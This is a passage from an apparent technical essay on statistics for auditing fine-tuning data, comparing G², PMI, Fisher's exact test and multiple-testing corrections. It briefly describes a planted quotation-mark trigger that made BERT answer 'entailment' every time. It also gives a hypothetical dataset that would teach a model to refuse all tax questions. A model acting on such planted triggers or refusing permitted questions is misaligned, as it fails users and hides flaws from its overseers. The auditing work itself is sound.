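The part of the formula inside the brackets contains the same ratio as PMI. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, shows what follows from this. If *N* is the number of rows, each observed count is *N* times the share of rows in that cell. Taking *N* outside the sum gives

G² = 2*N* × the sum over all four cells of [p(x, y) × ln (p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)))]

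Here x is whether the prompt concept is present, and y is whether the response concept is present. The sum is mutual information in its modern sense, which is the average PMI over all the rows, in natural logarithms. It measures how much, on average, knowing about one concept reduces uncertainty about the other. For pets and proverbs it is 0.03315, and multiplying by 20,000 gives 663 again. Moore later learned that the identity had been in print since 1959, though hardly anyone working on language statistics seemed to know it.

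G² grows linearly with the number of rows when the proportions in the data stay the same. Pets and proverbs would have a G² of 66 in 1,000 rows and 6,630 in 100,000, with a PMI of 4.32 in both. Moore therefore suggests mutual information for comparing links across collections of different sizes.

Dividing by 2*N* doesn't change the order of the pairs within one dataset, because every pair has the same *N*. Frequent pairs still have an advantage, because mutual information is an average over all rows. However reliable the link between falconry and Esperanto, it says something useful about only two responses in 10,000. The ceiling on G² therefore rises with frequency, while the ceiling on PMI falls:

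| Rows in which a perfect pair occurs | PMI | G² |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13.29 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.29 | 38 |
| 120 | 6.38 | 1,300 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 13,863 |

In this dataset, a concept that occurs in two rows can't score more than 38 with any other concept. Two concepts that always occur together must do so in at least 54 rows to outrank the pair of pets and proverbs.

### Attraction and avoidance look alike

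G² measures how far a table departs from independence, but not in which direction. If pet prompts and numbered lists were independent, we would expect 120 rows to contain both. If none of the 400 replies to pet prompts contained a list, G² would be 292. If 282 of them did, it would be 291. G² is therefore almost the same for a dataset that would teach a model to avoid lists when replying to pet prompts and one that would teach it to use them.

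G² does not show whether a pair occurs more or less often than expected, so the joint count must also be compared with the expected count. Gries multiplies G² by −1 when a pair occurs less often than expected, while Moore's analysis keeps only the pairs that occur more often. Baroni and Evert have their students count how many of the 100 top-scoring word pairs in a corpus are "anti-collocations", pairs that occur less often than expected by chance.

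G² can be given a negative sign when a combination occurs less often than expected. Signed G² handles missing combinations better than NPMI, which is −1 for all of them. Its magnitude is 292 when the expected count was 120, but only 0.003 for two concepts that occur in four rows each. An auditor looking for habits of avoidance can sort by signed G² and start from the bottom of the list.

### How much of the score is frequency?

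Gries argues that G² hardly deserves to be called an association measure. In his example, an invented word occurs 400 times in a corpus of 10 million, 50 of them in a construction that itself occurs 1,000 times, and G² is 622. Multiplying all four cells by ten raises G² to 6,222, but the log odds ratio stays at 7.32 to two decimal places. G² can also rise without the whole corpus growing. When Gries doubles only the word's frequency, keeping one occurrence in eight inside the construction, G² rises to 1,239.

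Campaign speeches by Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump provide a more striking example. "Hillaryclinton", from the address of her website, occurs 26 times in her speeches and never in his, so it always identifies the speaker. "About" occurs 579 times in her speeches and 1,386 times in his, which contain nearly four times as many words. It is only slightly more typical of Clinton, and the better guess for a speaker who uses it is still Trump. Yet the G² scores are almost equal, at 81.6 for "hillaryclinton" and 81.7 for "about", while the odds ratios are about 201.5 and 1.6.

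The same thing can happen in fine-tuning data. Suppose that a prompt concept and a response concept each occur in half of the 10,000 rows and occur together in 2,654, where chance would give 2,500. The response concept then occurs in 53% of the rows with the prompt concept and 47% of the others. The log-likelihood ratio for this small difference is 38, the same as for falconry and Esperanto.

To see how general the pattern is, Gries fitted curves to predict G² for the nouns that follow "fast" and its three near-synonyms. R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) was between 0.93 and 0.98 when the predictor was the logarithm of the joint count, and between 0.03 and 0.06 when it was the log odds ratio. When he used both together, a stronger association raised G² very little among rare pairs and more among frequent ones. "Fast" therefore gets nearly the same G² with "roads"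 (42.4) as with "sealynx" (43.8), the noun most strongly associated with it.

These figures describe the nouns that follow four adjectives in a corpus of 98 million words, where most expected counts are likely to be small and a higher joint count nearly always means a larger departure from chance. Fine-tuning data also contains very common concepts, and for those a high joint count doesn't guarantee a high G². Pets and the cheerful persona share 400 rows but have a G² of 0. If proverbs ended 1,500 responses instead of 150, and 120 of them still followed pet prompts, G² would drop from 663 to 61.

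### What an auditor finds at the top of the list

| Pair | Joint count | PMI | Chi-squared | G² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-off pair | 2 | 12.29 | 10,000 | 38 |
| Artifact pair | 120 | 4.32 | 2,291 | 663 |
| Genre pair | 1,900 | 0.66 | 972 | 965 |
| Constant feature | 400 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

G² moves falconry and Esperanto to a distant third, but it puts steps and numbered lists first. In a real dataset, this would happen with many more pairs. A customer-support dataset links questions about refunds to replies about refunds, and a programming dataset links requests for code to blocks of code. These links define the task. They are fairly strong and occur in much of the data, so they fill the top of a list sorted by G², and an auditor may have to read past hundreds of them to find the first unexpected link.

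Some pairs lower in the ranking matter more than their position suggests. In the earlier example, the dataset has 1,000 refusals and all 50 tax prompts receive one, which gives a G² of 233. That is about a quarter of the score for the ordinary preference for numbered steps, even though the tax pattern has no exceptions and a model could easily learn from it to refuse every question about tax.

Gries suggests that linguists have still been happy with lists sorted by G² because frequent combinations tend to be spread evenly through a corpus and people recognise them, so the lists look right. Such a list is of some use to a dictionary-maker, who wants the familiar combinations of a language, but an auditor needs nearly the opposite, because a familiar link is usually one that the makers of the dataset intended.

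There is still a reasonable case for G². Moore argues that mutual information is at least as plausible a measure of strength as the degree of surprise, so G² could be a good measure of association even if it gave bad p-values. He and Gries disagree partly about what "strength" should mean. Gries wants to know how reliably one word goes with another when it occurs. Mutual information also reflects how often the word occurs, and there is some reason to care about that in training data, because each row adjusts the model a little. A link found in 1,900 rows can therefore influence the model far more often than a link found in two. If two artifacts are equally reliable, it is probably better to fix the one in more rows first.

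G² also ranks coincidences lower than PMI and NPMI do. Two concepts that occur in four rows each and share one outranked pets and proverbs under both of those measures, but their G² is 11, compared with 663 for pets and proverbs. Low-ranked pairs can still pass a significance threshold, however. A perfect pair that occurs in a single row scores 20, which is above the conventional threshold of 10.83 for a p-value of 0.001, so an auditor who kept everything above that threshold would keep all such pairs.

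G² is most useful after the links that belong to the task have been removed. If the auditor could recognise the link between steps and numbered lists as normal and remove it, the link between pets and proverbs would top the remaining list. It also helps to show a measure of strength, such as the log odds ratio, beside G² to distinguish strong links from merely common ones.

### Local mutual information in earlier searches for dataset bias

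Researchers looking for give-away words have often used a close relative of G², local mutual information (LMI). It takes one cell of the table, the one where both concepts occur, and multiplies its share of the rows by PMI:

LMI = p(x, y) × log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

LMI is the joint count times PMI, divided by the number of rows, so it also ranks steps and numbered lists first. Unlike G², it is negative for pairs that occur together less often than expected, so its sign shows the direction of the association. But it favours frequent pairs even more than G² does, because it leaves out the three other cells of the table, which partly offset the joint cell in G². Steps and numbered lists score 2.4 times as high as pets and proverbs under LMI, and 1.5 times as high under G².

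*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applies LMI to FEVER, a dataset in which each claim comes with evidence that supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. A model that saw only the claims still chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To find which phrases in the claims predicted the label, the researchers used LMI, which picks out phrases that are both frequent and informative. Ranking phrases by the proportion of their occurrences that had a given label would have favoured rare ones.

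"Did not" ranked first for refuted claims, followed by "yet to" and "does not". Of the claims containing "did not", 83% were refuted. The people who wrote the false claims had often just negated true ones. Because the ranking also favours frequent phrases, "to be" came eighth, ahead of "unable to", even though only half of the claims containing "to be" were refuted, compared with 88% for "unable to".

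Schuster and colleagues then wrote new claims and evidence so that, across the enlarged test set, every phrase was equally common in supported and refuted claims. BERT, an early language model, was 86.2% accurate on the original supported and refuted examples and 58.3% accurate on the new ones. This is good evidence that the model had relied on wording in the claims. It doesn't show that the phrases at the top of the LMI list caused most of the drop in accuracy, because the new test made every other phrase uninformative too.

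Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) compared LMI with model behaviour more directly in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They ranked the words of the training data by LMI, then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to BERT's answers. In 25.3% of MultiNLI examples, the most influential word was in the top 5% of the LMI list, and in 66.0% at least one of the three most influential words was. The figures for FEVER were 10.8% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the words at the top of the list. But the figures are hard to judge on their own, because a word chosen at random would often be in the top 5% too. That part of the list consists largely of function words, punctuation and numbers, which make up much of any sentence.

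Their other experiment more clearly supports the idea that models learn frequent links. They added an unusual quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples (about 3% of the training data). The trained model, a smaller version of BERT, answered "entailment" for every test example with the mark, whatever the correct label. But the planted link was both frequent and almost free of exceptions, so the result can't show which property mattered.

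Function words ranked high again in *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which computed LMI only for the words that most influenced a trained model on MultiNLI. The top words for contradiction, "not", "no" and "never", made sense, but the entailment list began with "the" and "and", which are little evidence of whether one sentence follows from another. Filtering out every word that ranked in the top ten for both labels changed accuracy on the paper's harder test sets by at most 0.3 points. Such a filter removes words that are common under every label, but it would not remove the pairing of steps with numbered lists, because a request for steps, like an artifact, is linked to one particular kind of response.

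## Fisher's exact test, and what its p-value measures

The p-value for G² comes from comparing it with a smooth curve that fits well only when the counts are large. Fisher's exact test instead counts all the tables that chance could have produced. Linguists say they use it because it is accurate, and *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) cites four earlier works that recommend it for two-word sequences.

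R. A. Fisher explained the test with a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. *Fishing for Exactness* (Pedersen, 1996) works through the example, in which she tastes eight cups, four of each kind, and picks the four that she thinks had the milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, and only one is entirely right, so a guesser would succeed with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014. Another 16 ways have three cups right, so a guesser would get at least three right with a probability of 17/70, or 0.243, yet Pedersen takes even three correct cups as a sign that she isn't guessing.

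### Counting the possible tables

The same reasoning works for rows of data. The test holds the marginal counts fixed and assumes that chance alone decided which rows got which response concept. "Esperanto" occurs in two of the 10,000 responses. There are 49,995,000 ways to choose two rows from 10,000, and only one of them picks both falconry prompts. The p-value is therefore 1 / 49,995,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

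For pets and proverbs, chance has to place 150 proverbs. If *k* of them fall in the 400 rows with pet prompts, the other 150 − *k* fall in the remaining 9,600. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the probability of exactly *k* joint rows is

P(*k*) = C(400, *k*) × C(9,600, 150 − *k*) / C(10,000, 150)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. In a large dataset every exact joint count is improbable, so the probability of a single count isn't a useful score. For steps and numbered lists, even the most likely joint count, 1,200, has a probability of only 1.8%. The test therefore adds up the probabilities of the observed table and all other tables at least as extreme. For pets and proverbs, these are the tables with joint counts from 120 to 150, where 150 is the highest count possible.

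Here "extreme" means only a larger joint count. Moore prefers this one-sided version because he wants to rule out both independence and co-occurrence below chance. A two-sided test also adds the probabilities of the equally improbable tables at the other end, so it can give a low p-value to concepts that occur together less often than chance predicts. Pedersen calls his test one-sided, but his results match the two-sided version. He tested which words come before "industry" in 1.4 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. "Glass industry" occurs twice, against an expected 0.04, and "in industry" occurs seven times, against an expected 21. Both get a p-value of 0.0006. An auditor looking for concepts that rarely occur together can use the opposite one-sided test, which adds the probabilities of the tables with joint counts from zero up to the observed one.

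### Large factorials

The formula contains factorials such as 10,000!, which has more than 35,000 digits. A computer can avoid such numbers by adding and subtracting their logarithms, which Moore gets from a fast and very accurate approximation. Only the first table needs this treatment. Each later probability is the previous one multiplied by a simple fraction. Going from 120 joint rows to 121, for example, the fraction is

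(280 × 30) / (121 × 9,571) = 0.0073

The numerator contains the old table's counts of pet prompts without a proverb and proverbs without a pet prompt. The denominator contains the new table's counts of rows with both concepts and rows with neither. The probabilities of the later tables shrink so fast that together they add less than 1% to the first table's probability, so the program can stop early. If one of the concepts is rare, there are few tables to add.

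Moore's calculations for half a million pairs of English and French sentences took 66.7 minutes with the exact test and 57.4 with an approximation from G². The many rare pairs in a fine-tuning dataset share the same few sets of counts, so a program can store each p-value and reuse it.

### Where the exact test and G² differ

| Pair | G² | p-value read from G² | Exact p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
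| One-off pair | 38 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Artifact pair | 663 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵ |
| Genre pair | 965 | 7 × 10⁻²¹² | 7 × 10⁻²¹² |
| Constant feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods measure evidence, so they rank the pairs in the same order, with steps and numbered lists first. The cheerful persona gets a p-value of exactly 1 because it occurs in every row, which leaves only one possible table.

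The p-values agree for steps and numbered lists, but for falconry and Esperanto the G² p-value is about 30 times too small. Their joint count can only be 0, 1 or 2, and a smooth curve approximates three separate values poorly. The curve also covers departures in both directions, so halving the G² p-value to match the one-sided test would double the error.

Two concepts that each occur in four rows and share one of them have an exact p-value of 0.0016. Their p-value from G² is 0.0007, so the pair passes a threshold of 0.001 only under G².

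Pedersen found a similar pattern in 24 word pairs ending in "industry". The exact test and G² ranked them almost identically, with two swaps between neighbours near the bottom of the list, where all the p-values round to zero. The p-values differed more for weakly linked pairs. For "services industry", the exact test gave 0.39 and G² gave 0.53. Pearson's chi-squared test did much worse, giving "utility industry", which occurs once, a p-value of 0.0007 when the exact value was 0.07.

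Moore made the comparison on a far larger scale, using 19.5 million pairs of English and French words that occurred together more often than expected by chance. The exact p-value was very close to e^−(G²/2 + 1.15), and this formula accounted for 99.9986% of the variation in the logarithm of the p-value. A formula that fits this closely over a huge range can still have sizeable errors for particular pairs. For falconry and Esperanto, it gives a p-value about 12 times too small.

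The errors mattered when Moore estimated how many of the pairs above a given score were coincidences. The estimates based on G² were too low at all but the loosest cut-offs. The worst estimate was about an eighth of the exact figure, at a cut-off just below the score of a pair of words that each occur only once and occur together. Moore notes that this is much better than the normal curve, which can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. But the exact test took only 16% longer, so he sees no reason to accept the error.

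Weeber, Vos and Baayen, in *Extracting the Lowest-Frequency Words* (2000), show how the choice of test affects results for the rarest words. They searched medical abstracts for terms that occur near "side effect". At the 5% level, roughly twice as many words were significant under G² as under the exact test. For a word that occurs only once, the exact p-value is the share of the text that lies near "side effect", so either all such words found there are significant or none are, depending on how wide an area the researcher searches. Weeber and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers remove words that occur only once before they run any tests.

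The same happens in fine-tuning data. Suppose a response concept occurs in only one of 10,000 rows. Under Fisher's exact test, its association with a prompt concept in that row is significant at the 5% level if the prompt concept occurs in 500 rows or fewer. Under G², the limit is about 1,470 rows.

### A link to TF-IDF

Search engines have long used a formula that is related to Fisher's p-value. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, scores how characteristic a word is of a document:

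TF-IDF = occurrences in the document × log (number of documents / number containing the word)

*A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque, 2025) connects TF-IDF to the negative logarithm of the test's one-sided p-value. In the simplest case, which is artificial, all documents have the same length and each contains either only the word being scored or only other words. The two quantities then converge as the number of documents grows.

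In the earlier example, refusals make up a tenth of the 10,000 responses, and all 50 tax prompts receive one. The chance of drawing 50 refusals in a row is roughly 0.1⁵⁰, and its negative natural logarithm is 50 × ln 10 = 115. Fisher's exact test gives 116. The negative log of the p-value is therefore close to the joint count multiplied by the negative log of the refusal rate, so ranking by p-value favours frequent pairs, as ranking by G² does.

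The two methods agree much less closely on realistic text. In one of the paper's examples, a word that occurs seven times in a 75-word document gets 10.1 from the exact test and 18.8 from TF-IDF. Sheridan and colleagues call their results "tenuous bridges" between the two methods. An auditor who uses TF-IDF to find the typical words of a group of responses is doing something like a significance test, but can't convert the scores into p-values.

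### Collostructional analysis

Linguists also use Fisher's p-value to rank associations, without much concern for whether each one passes a threshold. *Collostructions* (Stefanowitsch and Gries, 2003) introduced collostructional analysis, which measures how strongly a grammatical pattern attracts particular words. For example, the pattern "[noun] waiting to happen" occurs 35 times in the British National Corpus. "Accident" fills the noun slot 14 times and has a p-value of 2 × 10⁻³⁴. "Disaster" ranks next, with 12 occurrences and a p-value of 1 × 10⁻³³.

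"Welkom", a rare name that occurs once in the pattern, ranks third with a p-value of 0.00004. It would rank first by PMI, because its joint count is about 22,000 times the expected count, compared with about 470 times for "accident".

Stefanowitsch and Gries knew that researchers normally rank by effect size, but wanted a score that also reflects the number of examples. If "accident" had filled 8 of 20 slots instead of 14 of 35, its share would still be 40%, but its p-value would rise to 3 × 10⁻²⁰. They considered this dependence on the number of examples an advantage, because people probably learn a combination better when they meet it more often.

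Schmid and Küchenhoff (2013), in *Collostructional analysis and other ways of measuring lexicogrammatical attraction*, object that a p-value measures evidence against independence, not the strength of an association. Their invented example compares two words in a corpus of 10 million constructions, including 22,000 of the type under study. One word occurs 100 times, 40 of them in that construction (40%). The other occurs 5,000 times, 119 of them in that construction (2.4%). Both p-values are nonetheless about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁹.

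The p-value from Fisher's exact test doesn't separate the strength of an association from the amount of data, because it combines both in a single number. Schmid and Küchenhoff attribute this to the test using only the joint count and the marginal counts, which they think means it ignores the other cells. But those counts determine the other cells, so the test has all the information in the table.

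The p-value also doesn't distinguish between a prompt feature that predicts the response and a response that predicts the feature. If the tax example were reversed, with 1,000 tax prompts and only 50 refusals, all in reply to tax prompts, the p-value would still be about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹, even though refusals would follow 5% of tax prompts instead of all of them.

Schmid and Küchenhoff also object that the p-value can be too small for a computer to display. For "give" in sentences like "she gave him a book", the computer printed 0. They suggest that only a more powerful computer could do better, but the program can avoid the problem by keeping the logarithm of the p-value and never converting it back. Otherwise, an auditor with a large dataset might find hundreds of pairs tied at zero. The pair of pets and proverbs would be among them if the dataset were three times as large.

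Gries (2015), in *More (old and new) misunderstandings of collostructional analysis*, replies that the method works with any association measure, and that his software has always offered several, including the odds ratio. He still defends Fisher's test because of its results. For the "give" pattern, Fisher's test, PMI and the log odds ratio all rank "give" first. Fisher's test ranks "tell", "send" and "offer" next, while the other two rank rare verbs such as "award" and "allocate" highly. In two experiments, Fisher's p-values also predicted how people completed sentences and how fast they read them, while raw frequency did not. The experiments compared p-values only with frequency, so they don't show that a p-value works better than an effect size.

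Fisher's ranking, like a list sorted by G², favours familiar combinations, which are more useful to a linguist than to an auditor. Gries's position later shifted, and by 2022 he was criticising G² for mixing frequency with association. The same criticism applies to Fisher's p-value.

### Are the marginal counts really fixed?

The woman in Fisher's example knew that there were four cups of each kind, so the marginal counts were fixed by the design. In most datasets, these totals aren't fixed in advance. If the same people wrote another 10,000 rows, they probably wouldn't produce exactly 400 pet prompts and 150 proverbs again. Weeber and colleagues argue that treating the totals as fixed makes the test too cautious, so it misses some words that really are unusually distributed. In a second task, finding Dutch verbs that go with the particle "af", they compensated by relaxing the threshold from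 5% to 10%.

Fisher's defence was that the marginal counts are "almost ancillary", meaning they carry almost no information about whether the two concepts are linked. *Fisher exact scanning for dependency* (2016) repeats this argument.

For fine-tuning data there is also a more concrete justification. Randomly reassigning the responses to the prompts leaves the marginal counts unchanged, and the exact p-value is the probability that such a shuffle would produce at least as many joint rows as the actual data has. This comparison is sensible for an auditor who wants to know whether prompts and responses are paired in an unusual way.

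### Language is never random

Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, raises a more basic objection that applies even when the p-value is exact. People choose words for a purpose, so no two features of language are perfectly independent. With enough data, a test will almost always detect the dependence, even if it is too small to matter.

Kilgarriff asks whether supermarket customers who buy cat food are more or less likely to buy shoe polish. The two have no obvious connection, but both purchases may vary slightly with income, the weather or the day of the week. Data from a thousand shopping trips would reveal the link between strawberries and cream but not one between cat food and shoe polish, though data from a billion trips probably would reveal that too.

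A large fine-tuning dataset has the same problem. Suppose a prompt concept and a response concept each occur in half of the rows, and the response concept occurs in 50.5% of rows with the prompt concept and 49.5% of rows without it. With 10,000 rows, the exact p-value is 0.16. With a million rows and the same proportions, it is about 10⁻²³.

Kilgarriff also tested the claim on real text. He randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and compared how often each word occurred in each half. If the words themselves had been distributed at random, his measure of the difference would have averaged 0.5. It averaged 18.8 for the ten most common words and was still 1.15 for the rarest group. Most of the common words therefore differed "significantly" between two halves that had no meaningful difference.

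This experiment applies less directly to fine-tuning data than the argument does. Words cluster within texts, so a few texts about one subject can make a word much more common in one half. Counting a concept only once per row removes the clustering within rows, but not the similarity between rows by the same writer.

Kilgarriff still sees a use for significance tests on small samples. When data are limited, only a fairly strong link can produce a low p-value, so the test helps separate meaningful links from arbitrary ones. He accepts Dunning's concern about accurate probabilities for rare events and objects mainly to testing common ones. Fisher's test is therefore most useful for rare concepts in a fine-tuning dataset and least useful for concepts that occur in thousands of rows, where almost any difference is significant.

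Koplenig (2019) goes further and argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance testing, because their collections of text don't meet the conditions for drawing conclusions about a language as a whole. An auditor usually needs to draw conclusions only about the dataset itself, since that is what the model will train on. The model can learn from a coincidence in that data, so a high p-value doesn't make a link harmless. A low p-value gives the auditor a reason to look for a cause, such as a writer who is fond of proverbs, and to expect the same link in any further data from that source.

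## False alarms from millions of pairs and from repeated text

Fisher's p-value applies to a single pair chosen before anyone looks at the counts, but an auditor scores every possible pair and then reads the most extreme ones. With 625 million possible pairs of attribute clusters, a coincidence that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any one pair should occur about 625 times.

### Concepts that occur once

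Moore works through the simplest case, using 500,000 English sentences and their French translations. If an English word and a French word each occur once, they have a 1 in 500,000 chance of falling in the same sentence pair, so the exact p-value when they do is 0.000002. That looks like very strong evidence that one word translates the other.

But 17,379 English words and 22,512 French words occur once in this text, which makes 391,236,048 possible pairs. With a p-value of 0.000002 for each pair, 782.5 pairs should occur together by chance. Moore found 19,312 that did occur together, so about 4% of them are probably coincidences. This is still good evidence for the group as a whole, although 4% is about 20,000 times the p-value for a single pair. We can't tell from the counts which pairs are coincidences, because every pair has the same counts.

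Moore's text is full of real links because every sentence is paired with its translation. Fine-tuning data may have far fewer real links among its rarest concepts. Suppose 5,000 prompt concepts and 5,000 response concepts each occur once in the 10,000 rows. Each of the 25 million possible pairs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a row, so about 2,500 pairs should share one by chance, and every such pair has an NPMI of 1. If the auditor finds 2,600 of these pairs, nearly all are coincidences.

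Perfect pairs are much less likely to arise by chance when they occur in two rows. If 2,500 concepts on each side occur in exactly two rows, there are 6.25 million possible pairs, and each has a 1 in 49,995,000 chance of matching in both rows. The expected number of matches is 0.125. Chance would therefore produce a pair like falconry and Esperanto in only about one such dataset in eight, so a copied row is a more likely explanation.

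### Expected noise for any measure

Moore extends this reasoning to any score and any cut-off. For each combination of marginal counts, a program finds the smallest joint count whose score reaches the cut-off. Fisher's test gives the probability of a joint count at least that large, and the program multiplies this probability by the number of possible pairs with those marginal counts. The sum of these products is the number of pairs expected to reach the cut-off by chance alone. Dividing that sum by the number of pairs that actually reach the cut-off gives the expected noise.

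If the cut-off is 0.68, the NPMI of pets and proverbs, two concepts that occur in four rows each pass it if they share one row, which has a probability of 0.0016. With 2,000 such concepts on each side, about 6,400 pairs should pass by chance, in addition to the 2,500 pairs of concepts that occur once. If the cut-off is instead a G² of 663, the score of pets and proverbs, no pair from either group passes, because two concepts that occur in four rows each can't score more than 71.

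In Moore's translation data, the expected share of coincidental pairs was 26% at a G² cut-off of 10, 2% at 20 and below 1% at 22. At the conventional threshold of 10.83, roughly a fifth of the listed pairs would have been coincidences. These percentages depend on how many real links the data contains, so a fine-tuning dataset needs its own calculation.

The method treats every possible pair as unrelated, so it overestimates the noise when many pairs are truly linked. Moore considers this unimportant for the translations, where probably no more than about 1% of the 3.5 billion possible pairs are linked.

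### Stricter thresholds

Researchers more often deal with the number of tests by lowering the p-value that a pair must reach. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With the 61,521 labelled latents of Jiang and colleagues on each side, there are 3,784,833,441 pairs, so a 5% level becomes 0.05 / 3,784,833,441 = 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole table is then at most 5%. Pets and proverbs pass easily, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴⁵, but a perfect pair passes only if it occurs in at least three rows:

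| Rows in which a perfect pair occurs | Exact p-value | Passes Bonferroni? | Pairs needed at or below this p-value to pass Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | No | 7.6 million |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | No | 1,515 |
| 3 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | Yes | 1 |

The number of tests has to include the pairs that never occur. A pair is known to occur only because its concepts appeared together, so counting only those pairs would leave out most of the opportunities for coincidence. If a million pairs occurred, for example, dividing by a million would give a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which falconry and Esperanto would pass. Concepts that occur in only one or two rows can safely be left out, since no pair containing them could pass. If half the latents on each side were that rare, leaving them out would raise the threshold to 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

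Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, which is the significance level divided by the number of tests. It then reduces the divisor by one for each next-smallest p-value and stops when a pair fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer pairs. With billions of tests, the choice between them hardly matters, because even after a million pairs have passed, Holm's threshold is only 0.03% higher than Bonferroni's.

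The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the pairs that pass. It finds the largest number *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is no more than *k* times the Bonferroni threshold, and accepts the *k* pairs with the smallest p-values. The threshold is therefore looser when the dataset contains more links. Falconry and Esperanto would pass if 1,514 other pairs had p-values at least as low.

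This is awkward for an audit because most strong links in fine-tuning data are part of the task. Suppose the procedure accepts 2,000 pairs and 5% of them, or 100, are false alarms. If the auditor then dismisses 1,800 pairs as ordinary links, like the one between steps and numbered lists, the 100 false alarms could make up half of the remaining 200. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, preferred Holm for a related reason. They planned to interpret every significant SAE latent by hand, so they valued few false alarms over a long list.

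A corrected test can also replace the arbitrary minimum counts that PMI needs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tested 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference dataset with three labels. For a word that occurs *n* times and has a given label in a share *p* of those cases, they computed

z = (*p* − 1/3) / √(1/3 × 2/3 / *n*)

At a 1% level with a Bonferroni correction, *z* has to exceed about 5. To exceed that, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with the label in 57% of cases, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The test found many more words than a PMI ranking would, and the words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to". Such corrections remove coincidences, but they keep the slight, real dependences that Kilgarriff expects everywhere in large collections.

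### Combinations of more than two concepts

Bestgen's *Using Fisher’s Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* shows that a corrected significance test excludes fewer word sequences as the sequences get longer. The usual formula for the test covers only two words, so Bestgen shuffled a corpus of 4.2 million words of conversation 20 million times and counted how many shuffles contained each sequence at least as often as the original did. Among sequences that occurred at least three times in the original, 28% of two-word sequences, 64% of three-word sequences and 99% of four-word sequences were significant after Holm's correction. Randomly ordered words almost never produce the same four-word sequence three times, so nearly every four-word sequence passes.

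An auditor who searches for combinations of three concepts has the same problem. If pets, proverbs and numbered lists were all independent, they would occur together in 400 × 150 × 3,000 / 10,000² = 1.8 rows. Suppose lists are as common in the 120 rows with pets and proverbs as in the rest of the data. All three concepts then occur together in 36 rows, but the excess comes entirely from the association between pets and proverbs.

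Bestgen also tested how well each measure ranked the significant two-word sequences above the others. A simplified log-likelihood measure had an average precision of 0.99, compared with 0.28 for random ordering. MI³ scored 0.95, PMI 0.76 and raw frequency 0.59. MI³ did surprisingly well, but the comparison favours measures that combine strength of association with frequency, because significance tests also combine the two.

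Shuffling isn't practical for a full table of SAE latents, because measuring a p-value as small as 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ would take at least 76 billion shuffles.

### Three copies of one row

Moore notes that Fisher's test assumes only that the trials are independent. For fine-tuning data, this means each row should be a separate piece of evidence.

Suppose someone pastes an unusual row into the dataset three times. Any prompt concept and response concept that occur only in those three rows form a perfect pair, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹², and pass the Bonferroni threshold. If the row has ten such concepts in the prompt and ten in the response, 100 pairs pass. The test correctly rules out chance as an explanation for the matches, but they come from a copying mistake and are not evidence of how the data's makers answer such prompts.

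Moore's expected noise doesn't reveal the mistake either. Suppose 100 rows each occur twice, and each has five concepts on each side that occur nowhere else. They produce 2,500 perfect pairs, compared with the 0.125 expected by chance in the earlier example. The estimated noise is therefore 0.005%, even though all the pairs come from duplicates.

Copying also exaggerates the evidence for common concepts. If every row occurs ten times, a p-value of 0.05 falls to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If only some rows have copies, PMI and the odds ratio change too.

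Real datasets contain much more repetition than this. WildChat, a large collection of conversations between users and chatbots, supplied 100,000 of the 939,344 rows used to fine-tune the open model Tülu 3 (*Tulu 3*, 2024). *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single prompt template in 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) attributes much of the repetition to a few users who sent many similar prompts.

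Some repetition is deliberate. The makers of Tülu 3 included 24 prompts ten times each, for a total of 240 rows. *Nile-Chat* (2025) used a related mixture with 14 such prompts, also repeated ten times each, and describes them as prompts about the model's identity and creators. If two concepts occurred only in one of Tülu 3's repeated prompts and its response, the ten copies would give the pair a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁴.

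Templates can mislead an auditor even when no two rows are identical. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences in which it had to name the person receiving an object. They looked for SAE latents that were more active when the model failed, and 146 of 24,576 passed Holm's correction. The latent with the largest effect was described as being about cryptographic keys, but it was responding to "the keys", one of eight objects the template could insert. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that phrase and on 19 of the other 255.

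The phrase was still linked to failure when Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sentences with other random seeds, but this latent ranked first in only one of five runs. The 45 sentences are good evidence about one phrase in one template but very weak evidence about cryptography.

### Burstiness and dispersion

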